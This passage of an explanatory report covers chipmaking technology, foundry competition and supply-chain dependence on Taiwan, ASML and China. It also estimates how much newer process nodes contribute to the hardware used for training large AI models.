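Standard EUV has now reached the same kind of limit. A single exposure can print a pitch of about 26 nm at best, but the finest wires at 2 nm have a pitch of about 21 nm, according to the long-range roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec, reproduced by Cutress. Chipmakers have therefore begun to use double patterning with EUV as well.

High-NA scanners raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With k1 at 0.32, this reduces the smallest half-pitch from 13 nm to about 8 nm. In 2025 imec printed lines at a 20 nm pitch in a single exposure, as Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography* reports.

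A high-NA EUV scanner costs about $380 million, two to three times as much as a standard EUV scanner. It can expose only half the usual area at a time, 429 square millimetres instead of 858. The mask reflects EUV light well only over a narrow range of angles, so the designers had to shrink the image eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A phone chip fits into the smaller area, but the largest accelerator dies do not, so the fab has to print them in two halves and join the patterns precisely.

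Cutress also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that one high-aperture exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a standard one. At that ratio, a high-aperture exposure saves money only if it replaces at least three standard ones. SemiAnalysis did not expect the new machines to pay for themselves on most layers until around 2030.

In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made partly with high-aperture EUV, a laptop processor on its 18A process, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has also qualified the same layers on standard EUV scanners, so 18A does not depend on the new machines. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten of the new machines were running at four customers by September. TSMC plans to use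 them in volume from 2030. It is working with ASML on larger masks that would remove the need to join two halves, and ASML (2026) expects these masks to be ready for production by 2033.

### Yield and the size of the chip

All these steps leave defects on the wafer. Suppose defects fall at random and any one of them ruins the die it lands on. The average number of defects on a die is its area multiplied by the defect density, and the chance that a die has none is

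yield = exp(−area × defect density)

A wafer holds about 600 phone chips of 1 square centimetre, or 65 AI accelerator dies of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest size that a standard scanner can expose at once. The table uses a wafer price of $10,000, roughly what the earlier estimates imply for 7 nm. A density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre represents a new or troubled process, and 0.1 a mature one.

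| Defects per cm² | Chip | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafer cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Phone | 90% | 543 | $18 |
| 0.1 | Accelerator | 45% | 29 | $340 |
| 0.5 | Phone | 61% | 364 | $27 |
| 0.5 | Accelerator | 2% | 1.2 | $8,400 |

The higher defect density adds $9 to the cost of the phone chip, which a manufacturer of expensive phones can absorb, but it makes the accelerator about 25 times as expensive to produce. Since accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, a determined buyer might accept even that. Low output is a more serious problem, because 10,000 wafers a month would yield about 12,000 working accelerator dies, compared with 290,000 at the lower density. A manufacturer can therefore sell phone chips from a new process long before it can supply large AI chips in quantity.

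By the same formula, extra patterning steps can sharply reduce yield. If each step adds 0.005 defects per square centimetre, going from 20 steps to 40 raises the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2. Yield then falls from 90 to 82 per cent for the phone chip and from 45 to 20 per cent for the accelerator.

Real yields for large dies are usually better than this, partly because defects tend to cluster on some dies and miss others and, more importantly, because accelerators contain many identical cores and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. Suppose 100 cores occupy 6 of the 8 square centimetres, and the company sells every chip with only 90 of them active. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the cores on a die have three defects on average, and hardly any die has more than ten faulty cores. Only the remaining 2 square centimetres must be free of defects, which has a probability of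 exp(−1), or 37 per cent. Disabling a tenth of the cores therefore raises the usable share of dies from 2 to 37 per cent, or from about one per wafer to 24.

A designer can also build the accelerator from eight chiplets of 1 square centimetre, test them separately and package only the good ones. At the higher defect density, 61 per cent of the chiplets work, enough for about 45 complete accelerators per wafer before any losses in packaging. However, the package is more complicated, and the connections between chiplets are slower and less efficient than those within a single die.

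Both remedies reduce the effect of defect density on the supply of AI chips, so a manufacturer with a poor process can still produce useful accelerators if the chips suit that process. However, it gets fewer of them from each wafer than a competitor with a cleaner process, and they are usually slower.

### Which steps need new equipment

The change to FinFETs at 16/14 nm required new skills in etching and deposition more than in lithography. A fab has to etch tall, narrow fins and coat them evenly on three sides. In TSMC's 7 nm process the fins are 6 nm thick, so an error of 1 nm changes the thickness by a sixth.

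The best evidence that manufacturing equipment changes at 16/14 nm comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it added controls on etching, deposition and other tools that, it found, manufacturers use "with limited exceptions" only for logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm and below. The agency was defending its own rule, however, and some tools are used on both sides of the boundary. Companies pointed out that one entry in its first list covered tungsten deposition tools common since the 90 nm node, and that another covered cobalt tools widely used at 65 nm. The agency narrowed the first entry and dropped the second.

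TSMC's first 7 nm process used the same basic type of immersion scanner that prints 28 nm chips, with many more deposition and etching steps. To reach 7 nm, a manufacturer needs experience, tighter control and more machines rather than a new type of scanner. This makes it hard to block 7 nm production by restricting a single type of scanner without also affecting older nodes.

The move to EUV lithography is the clearest break from earlier methods, because it needs a different light source, optics and masks. It does not line up exactly with one node name, since Samsung's 7 nm process and TSMC's N7+ already used EUV, and a patient manufacturer can approach 5 nm without it. But every foundry that competes on cost relies on it from 5 nm onwards. Even there, EUV patterns only a few critical layers, and immersion scanners still do most of the patterning at TSMC's 3 nm node, according to Tom's Hardware.

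Etching changes again with gate-all-around transistors, which Samsung adopted at 3 nm and Intel and TSMC at about 2 nm. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium from the side so that the gate can fill the gaps around the remaining silicon sheets. The etch must do this while removing very little silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls one class of tool that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

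Several other node names, such as "Intel 7", mark no such change. TSMC's 12 nm and 4 nm processes are refinements of its 16 nm and 5 nm processes, respectively, and the metal pitch of its 10 nm process is 2 nm wider than that of its 7 nm process. A company can move between such similar processes mostly by adjusting and improving the equipment it already has.

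## Who can manufacture at each node, and where?

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies manufactured logic chips at 130 nm, then the leading edge. In late 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture in volume at 3 nm or below, and most of that production is in Taiwan. Many more companies make chips at older nodes, but a growing share of their factories are in China.

### Why most companies dropped out

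Companies usually stopped developing new nodes when the next one needed more investment than their sales could support. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would not develop logic processes beyond 45 nm. Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, handed production to foundries from 28 nm onwards. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay the foundry GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. Six companies reached 16/14 nm: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC.

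GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm process on indefinite hold in August 2018. Its sales that year were about $6 billion, while Bajarin estimates that a 5 nm factory with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion. AMD, its main customer for advanced processors, moved its 7 nm chips to TSMC. Departures like this strengthened the remaining companies, because the extra orders let them spread the cost of the next node over more wafers.

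A newcomer now has to invest long before it sells a chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the factories and reach high volume. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70 to 80 per cent of it for advanced processes. That share is at least $42 billion, or seven times GlobalFoundries' annual sales when it stopped developing leading-edge nodes.

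### The four contenders in late 2026

| Company | Newest process in volume production | Where | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2 nm | Taiwan | 3 nm in Arizona in 2027 and Japan in 2028; A14 in 2028 |
| Samsung | 2 nm | South Korea | 2 nm in Texas |
| Intel | 18A | Arizona and Oregon | 14A in 2028 |
| Rapidus | None | Prototypes in Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm, planned for 2027 |

TSMC makes its 2 nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. These chips brought in 8 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. Another 33 per cent came from 3 nm, 28 per cent from 5 nm, 10 per cent from 7 nm and about a fifth from older nodes.

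Samsung began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025, but it has had more trouble than TSMC attracting outside customers. Its largest known order came from Tesla, which agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from the factory Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas.

Intel's position was in doubt until recently. In July 2025 the company warned investors that it might abandon 14A, the successor to 18A, if no large customer wanted it, which would have left two companies at the leading edge. The US government then bought about a tenth of Intel. A year after the warning, Intel committed to producing 14A in volume in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). In November 2026 it announced its first outside customer for the 18A family, an unnamed buyer that chose a later version, 18A-P (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A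 chip process*).

Intel has cut the cost of 18A by 40 per cent, but its foundry division still loses money and reported a loss of $1.9 billion in October, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) points out that the company is also short of factory space after cancelling projects in three countries. One new factory, Fab 62 in Arizona, is now receiving its machines and should reach mass production by late 2028, according to *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* (Tom's Hardware).

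Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022, is trying to start at 2 nm with technology from IBM and no experience of earlier nodes. It made its first prototype transistors in July 2025. By then Japan's government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion) to the company, and the government has since promised more. The initial $12 billion is about a fifth of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026 alone. A working prototype is also weak evidence of what yield will be at high volume, so the target of volume production in 2027 is ambitious.

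Factory costs keep rising. AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5* (2025) puts the cost of TSMC's A14 site in Taichung at about $49 billion. That is well above Bajarin's estimate for a 2 nm factory, but the two figures can't be compared directly because AnySilicon doesn't give the site's capacity.

### Dependence on Taiwan and on ASML

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators made up about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025 and come from a separate supply chain.

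A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan would stop most production of AI accelerators. Customers could not simply move their orders to Samsung or Intel, because they would have to redo their chip layouts first and neither company has enough spare capacity. TSMC's expansion will reduce the dependence on Taiwan only slowly, since the company plans 13 more advanced chip and packaging factories there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

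All the leading manufacturers also depend on ASML, the only company that makes EUV scanners. It shipped 44 in 2024. ASML relies on single suppliers for critical parts, including two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, and it builds the light sources in San Diego. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV scanner to market.

If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, the supply of new chips would fall within weeks. Losing ASML would reduce supply more slowly, because fabs could keep running the scanners they already own as long as they had spare parts and people to service them. They could not, however, add capacity.

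### American production below 10 nm

The United States had 10 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022, but no capacity below 10 nm. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) takes both figures from a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group.

The study's figure of zero for the United States was partly a result of how companies name their nodes. Intel had been making chips in Arizona since 2020 on its 10 nm process, a rival to TSMC's 7 nm process. The study probably classified Intel's process by its name, which put it just outside the category. Still, no US factory made anything comparable to TSMC's 5 nm chips.

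TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production at 4 nm in late 2024. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the factory now contributes to profits.

AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives the size of Apple's order. If each chip is 1 square centimetre and a wafer yields 543 working chips, as in the earlier phone-chip example, the order takes about 184,000 wafers a year, or 15,000 a month. Many of Apple's chips are smaller, so the true number of wafers may be lower.

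Intel has added production at 18A. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, cites an estimate of up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites", which could mean 15,000 or 30,000 in total. Adding the wafers for Apple's chips brings the total to 30,000 to 45,000 a month, less than one of the large factories in Bajarin's estimates. This total excludes TSMC's Arizona output for other customers, such as Nvidia. Even so, the American share is still small, though no longer zero.

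Advanced chipmaking capacity in the United States should grow considerably. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging facilities. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the increase to a trade deal with Taiwan that January. Arizona would hold about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the company has built all of its announced factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 28 per cent of the world's capacity below 10 nm by 2032.

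Much of this is still only planned, and Wei told analysts that the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Arizona has also depended on Taiwan for later manufacturing steps. When Nvidia presented its first Arizona-made Blackwell accelerator wafer in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

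Cost looks like a smaller obstacle than it did. The National Academies estimate that production costs 20 to 30 per cent more in the United States, mostly because other governments pay larger subsidies. TSMC expects its new foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. It can afford that because its gross margin is about 66 per cent, but a foundry with ordinary margins would need continuing subsidies or customers willing to pay more.

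### Taiwan's rule on the newest nodes

Taiwan's government limits what TSMC may build abroad. For years its N−1 principle required foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to refuse overseas investments, and late that year officials described a stricter rule, N−2, with a two-generation gap.

How strict an N−2 rule is, under which TSMC's overseas factories must stay two generations behind Taiwan, depends on what counts as a generation. Arizona's 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm generation, two behind the 2 nm chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The second Arizona factory is due to start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC's latest full node will still be 2 nm then, because A14 is not due until 2028. The factory would meet an N−2 rule in 2027 only if Taiwan counted A16, a development of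 the 2 nm process, as a separate generation.

TSMC began mass-producing 3 nm chips in Taiwan in December 2022, nearly five years before the planned start in Arizona. The company also intends to make A14 chips in Arizona eventually, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Under either version of the rule, however, it would have to introduce newer processes in Taiwan first.

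### China's growing share of mature nodes

At 28 nm and above, the concern is dependence on China. The market research firm TrendForce put China's share of the world's foundry capacity at these nodes at about 30 per cent in 2023. Its forecasts for 2027 ranged from 33 to 39 per cent. Chinese foundries have large subsidies and a large home market, and export controls have given them a further reason to expand where they can still buy equipment. (SMIC's more advanced production is a separate matter.)

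American officials fear that Chinese companies will sell legacy chips below cost until competitors close, as happened with solar panels. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said her department had found Chinese legacy chips in two-thirds of American products that use chips. Half of the companies did not know where their chips came from.

The US Trade Representative opened an investigation that month under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. A year later it concluded that China's policies were unreasonable and harmed American commerce. But it set the new tariff at zero until June 2027 and said it would announce the later rate at least 30 days in advance. The two governments had agreed a trade truce weeks before, which probably explains the delay. An earlier 50 per cent tariff on Chinese semiconductors remained in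 force.

Even a high tariff on Chinese chips would miss most of them, because they usually enter the United States inside other goods. A company importing a washing machine from Mexico, for example, pays no tariff on the Chinese controller chip inside it. To tax these chips, customs officers would have to know the origin of every component, which many manufacturers do not know themselves.

### The Nexperia dispute

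In October 2025 the car industry's supply of very simple chips from Nexperia stopped. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes diodes, single transistors and basic logic chips. It sells more than 100 billion parts a year for about $2 billion, or roughly 2 cents each. It makes most of its wafers in Europe, but before the dispute over control of the company, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

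On 30 September the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to take power over major decisions at Nexperia. It feared that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. A day earlier the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, including Wingtech. A Dutch court suspended Zhang, and on 4 October China banned exports of Nexperia's products from its Chinese plants. Later that month Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

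Within about four weeks of the ban, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated the damage to its annual operating profit at ¥150 billion, about $1 billion. China began to exempt civilian orders in early November, after the trade truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

The company remains split. Its Chinese arm began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had gradually rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026, Yicai Global reports. In November Nexperia sued its own Chinese arm, Wingtech and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech denies the claims. It also said it would appeal a Dutch ruling that restricts its actions, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to the Chinese state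 newspaper Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a stake in Nexperia.

Nexperia is an imperfect test of dependence on mature nodes because most of its products are not logic chips and the missing step was packaging, not wafer manufacturing. Policymakers who counted only Chinese fabs at 28 nm and above would have overlooked the dependence on packaging.

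### Which dependence is the greater risk?

Those who worry more about mature chips point out that nearly every industry uses them, and that a missing 2-cent part can stop a $30,000 car from leaving the factory. A carmaker must also test a replacement before using it, which can take months. Low prices discourage investment outside China. TSMC is adding mature capacity in Japan and Germany, but mainly for camera sensors, cars and industrial equipment. Wei described demand for ordinary mature chips as weak.

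Weak demand also leaves factories elsewhere with room for more orders. Many companies know how to make these chips, they can buy the machines from several suppliers, and new plants cost much less. TSMC and its partners budgeted just over €10 billion for a factory in Dresden that will make 40,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 to 12 nm. TSMC's first Japanese factory began production less than three years after construction started.

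Simple chips are also cheap to stockpile. Suppose a car contains 500 Nexperia parts at 2 cents each. A factory that builds 200,000 cars a year could hold a six-month reserve for about $1 million, a thousandth of what the shortage cost Honda. Many car companies still kept too little stock after a worse shortage in 2021. More complex chips, such as the controllers in brakes and engines, cost more to store and are harder to replace, because each has its own software.

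A cut in the supply of mature chips would at first hurt more industries than a cut in advanced chips, but companies and governments could limit the damage with stockpiles and alternative suppliers, and rebuild capacity within a few years. They have no comparable remedy for the loss of TSMC's newest factories. Taiwan is also a major producer of mature chips, through UMC and TSMC's older plants, so a crisis there would cut off both kinds at once and leave the world more dependent on China for mature chips.

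## How much does the node matter for training large AI models?

The accelerators that train AI models are the main reason TSMC's newest factories would be so hard to replace. A newer node lets a developer train the same model with fewer chips and less electricity, but it is only one source of progress. Between Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, and its B200, a 5 nm-class chip from 2024, computation per watt rose 2.9-fold. The new node probably contributed a factor of about 1.4, and better design a factor of about 2.

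### From transistors to a trained model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it processes training data. Language models process the data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token and trains on 42 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 2 trillion × 42 trillion operations, or about 5 × 10^26.

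With more transistors, a designer can fit more arithmetic circuits into an accelerator, and with less energy per switch, the chip can run them without overheating. For a whole training run,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and engineers have to restart part of the work when hardware fails.

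A developer with slower chips can compensate by using more of them or by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The site's power supply and the developer's budget limit the number of chips.

### The leading accelerators

The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. Chips can represent numbers with 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but it also makes the multiplying circuits smaller and leaves less data to move. The 8-bit and 4-bit columns cover floating-point formats, the kind that training normally uses.

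| Accelerator | Node | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Power (watts) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | – | – | 400 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5 nm family | 989 | 1,979 | – | 700 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 5 nm family | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 19.2 |
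| AMD MI455X (2026) | 2 and 3 nm | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | over 2,000 | 23.3 |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | 3 or 2 nm | – | – | 12,600 | – | 6.5 |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia's product page. For the H100, Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 teraflops, but according to a footnote in its data sheet (Nvidia, 2024), that speed requires "sparsity" and is halved without it. Sparsity here means that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Large training runs rarely meet that condition, so 989 teraflops is the right figure.

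Glenn Lockwood lists the B200's 16-bit speed when it runs at 1,000 watts. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200* gives the same speed and adds the memory bandwidth. The GB200 version runs at 1,200 watts and reaches 2,500 teraflops at 16-bit precision.

The newest chips are less well documented. Nvidia publishes Rubin's speeds but not its power use, so that figure comes from a weaker source, AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. AMD publishes the MI455X's speeds and, on its series page, the bandwidth, while the power figure comes from a news site, AlgeriaTech. Reports disagree on the node of Google's chip. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts it in TSMC's 3 nm family, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says that TSMC apparently uses 2 nm for at least the computing dies.

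### A run of 5 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer wants to complete 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. One H100 would perform

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.42 × 10^21 operations

The run therefore needs about 146,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, they draw 102 megawatts (MW).

| Accelerator | Chips, 16-bit | Power, 16-bit (MW) | Chips, 8-bit | Power, 8-bit (MW) |
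|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 464,000 | 185 | – | – |
| H100 | 146,000 | 102 | 73,000 | 51 |
| B200 | 64,000 | 64 | 32,000 | 32 |
| Rubin | 36,000 | 65–83 | 8,300 | 15–19 |
| MI455X | 29,000 | over 58 | 7,200 | over 14 |

The 8-bit columns are optimistic because they count every operation as 8-bit, whereas developers usually keep some sensitive steps at higher precision. Faster arithmetic also leaves a chip waiting for data more of the time, which lowers utilisation.

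These figures exclude other processors, network switches and cooling. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the 16-bit run on Rubin needs a site of about 90 MW.

A run of this size was at the frontier in 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 need nearly 5 × 10^27 operations, or about 1.4 million H100s for 100 days. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and could finish the example run in about ten days.

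The A100s would need 185 MW, almost three times as much power as the B200s. That is a serious handicap, but the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of capacity. A developer limited to A100s could still complete the run if it could obtain 464,000 of them and keep them working together.

Hardware costs differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so 146,000 of them would cost $3.8 billion. An A100 delivered 0.63 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in 2023, and a GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much. The same computing capacity would cost about $6.0 billion in A100s and $2.2 billion in GB200s.

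A developer can reuse the chips after the run. If they last four years, 100 days use up about 7 per cent of their value, or $260 million for the H100s. Their electricity would cost about $20 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chips would cost more, about $930 million at the $2.65 an hour that Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists for November 2026. Because the electricity bill is comparatively small, better energy efficiency is valuable mainly for letting more chips share a limited power supply.

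### Separating the node from the rest of the design

TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process and the B200 on 4NP, both in its 5 nm family, as Epoch AI notes in its methodology. Comparing the two chips therefore shows how much an accelerator can improve with almost no change of node.

| Change | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 7 to 5 nm | almost none | 5 to 3 nm |
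| Large computing dies | 1 in both | 1 to 2 | 2 in both |
| 16-bit speed | 3.2× | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| 16-bit speed per die | 3.2× | 1.1× | 1.8× |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.8× | 1.6× | 0.8–1.0× |
| 8-bit speed | – | 2.3× | 3.9× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 2.3× | 2.5× |

Most of the B200's extra speed comes from packaging. The H100 has one large computing die, while the B200 has two, each about as large as a lithography scanner can print, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging joins them to work as a single processor. Each die is only about 14 per cent faster than an H100. The example therefore needs 64,000 B200s instead of 146,000 H100s, but the number of large dies falls only from 146,000 to 129,000. Assuming similar yields, a foundry gets only slightly more 16-bit computing speed from each B200 wafer than from each H100 wafer.

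The power saving is a real improvement in the silicon and its design. An H100 uses 700 watts for its one die and memory, whereas a B200 uses 500 watts per die. Some of the saving may come from TSMC's refinements between 4N and 4NP, and the rest from Nvidia's circuits and more efficient operating settings. Nvidia's published figures do not separate these causes.

Memory had to get faster as well. At full speed, an H100 can perform 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and a B200 can perform 292. If Nvidia had kept the H100's memory, the B200's figure would be about 670, and any step of the calculation that performed fewer than 670 operations per byte would leave the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time.

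Number formats can raise a chip's advertised speed without a change of node. The H100's fastest floating-point format has 8 bits, and the B200 adds a 4-bit format that is 4.5 times as fast. The B300 uses the same 4NP process as the B200 and also has two dies of maximum size. DataCrunch reports that its 4-bit speed rises from 9,000 to 14,000 teraflops, while its 16-bit speed stays the same and its speed on 8-bit integers falls by 97 per cent. Nvidia moved circuits from work that mattered less to its customers to the 4-bit format they wanted.

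Networking also affects how fast a cluster trains. In its Blackwell data sheet, Nvidia (2025) claims that a system of GB200s trains a large language model four times as fast as H100s, and credits 8-bit arithmetic and faster links between the chips. The H100 also has 8-bit arithmetic, and a GB200 is only about 2.5 times as fast in the same format. The remaining factor of 1.6 must come from the links and software, or from a comparison that used different formats. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it derived its network's bandwidth from the needs of models with a trillion parameters.

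The H100 did use a newer node than the A100. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on a die of 826 square millimetres, according to Nvidia, and the H100 has 80 billion on a die of similar size. This 1.48-fold increase almost exactly matches the gain in density that Angstronomics measured between TSMC's 7 and 5 nm processes. But 16-bit speed rose 3.2 times, so each transistor did about twice as much arithmetic per second, because of better matrix circuits and a higher power limit.

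TSMC claims that moving from 7 to 5 nm cuts power by 30 per cent, which amounts to 1.43 times as much computation per watt. The H100 does 1.8 times as much computation per watt as the A100, so the node accounts for more than half of that improvement. The B200 added another factor of 1.6 with hardly any help from the node, so the node contributed a factor of 1.43 to the total 2.9-fold improvement from A100 to B200. *Defying Moore* gets a similar result using a model in which moving a chip from 7 to 5 nm, with nothing else changed, speeds up language models by a factor of only 1.3, partly because a new node does not make the memory any faster.

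Nvidia moved to 3 nm with Rubin, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports, but Rubin's 16-bit speed per watt is no better than the B200's and may be worse. Its 8-bit speed per watt is 1.7 to 2.2 times the B200's. Nvidia evidently used most of the additional transistors and energy savings for low-precision arithmetic. A developer that trained at 16 bits would need fewer Rubins than B200s, but would save no power. Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train certain large models with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 also depends on low precision, since Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

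### How quickly accelerators improve

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, finds from data on many chips that performance per chip has grown by about 60 per cent a year since 2015. An older estimate, which covers only 16-bit arithmetic, is lower, at 36 per cent a year (Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

Epoch AI's figures for energy efficiency are not quite consistent. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches 40 per cent annual growth. Epoch's 2026 overview also gives 40 per cent, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies about 29 per cent. The lower rate fits Nvidia's chips better, since their efficiency rose by a factor of 2.9 between 2020 and 2024, or about 30 per cent a year.

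By comparison, TSMC took three years to get from 3 nm to 2 nm and says the move cuts power use by 30 per cent. That works out at about 13 per cent more computation per watt each year. On these figures, the node accounts for a third to a half of the improvement in energy efficiency, with the rest coming from chip design and number formats.

The node contributes less to lower prices. An H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, a 16 nm chip. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost of a transistor fell only by a factor of about 2.2 over the same nodes. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips, which include the B200, use the same family of processes as the H100.

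Epoch's measure favours low-precision formats, because it multiplies speed by the number of bits and takes the best result. The GB300, a version of the B300, therefore scores 2.33 against the GB200's 1.76, although it is no faster at 16 bits. Profit margins also distort the comparison. Google's TPU v6e, another 5 nm chip, scores 5.9 times as high as the H100, partly because Epoch bases the TPU's cost on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's large margin.

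Better chips explain only part of the rapid growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and longer training runs account for a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale, they contribute a factor of 1.7. Faster chips contribute a factor of 1.6, which leaves about 1.8 for the use of more chips. Even if new nodes supplied half of the chips' improvement, they would account for only about a seventh of the growth in training compute on the same scale.

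That share could rise. Epoch thinks developers have captured most of the easy gains from lower precision, because they have already cut each number from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can hardly go lower. If so, improvements in future chips will depend more on new nodes, larger packages and better memory.

### CSET's cost model of 2020

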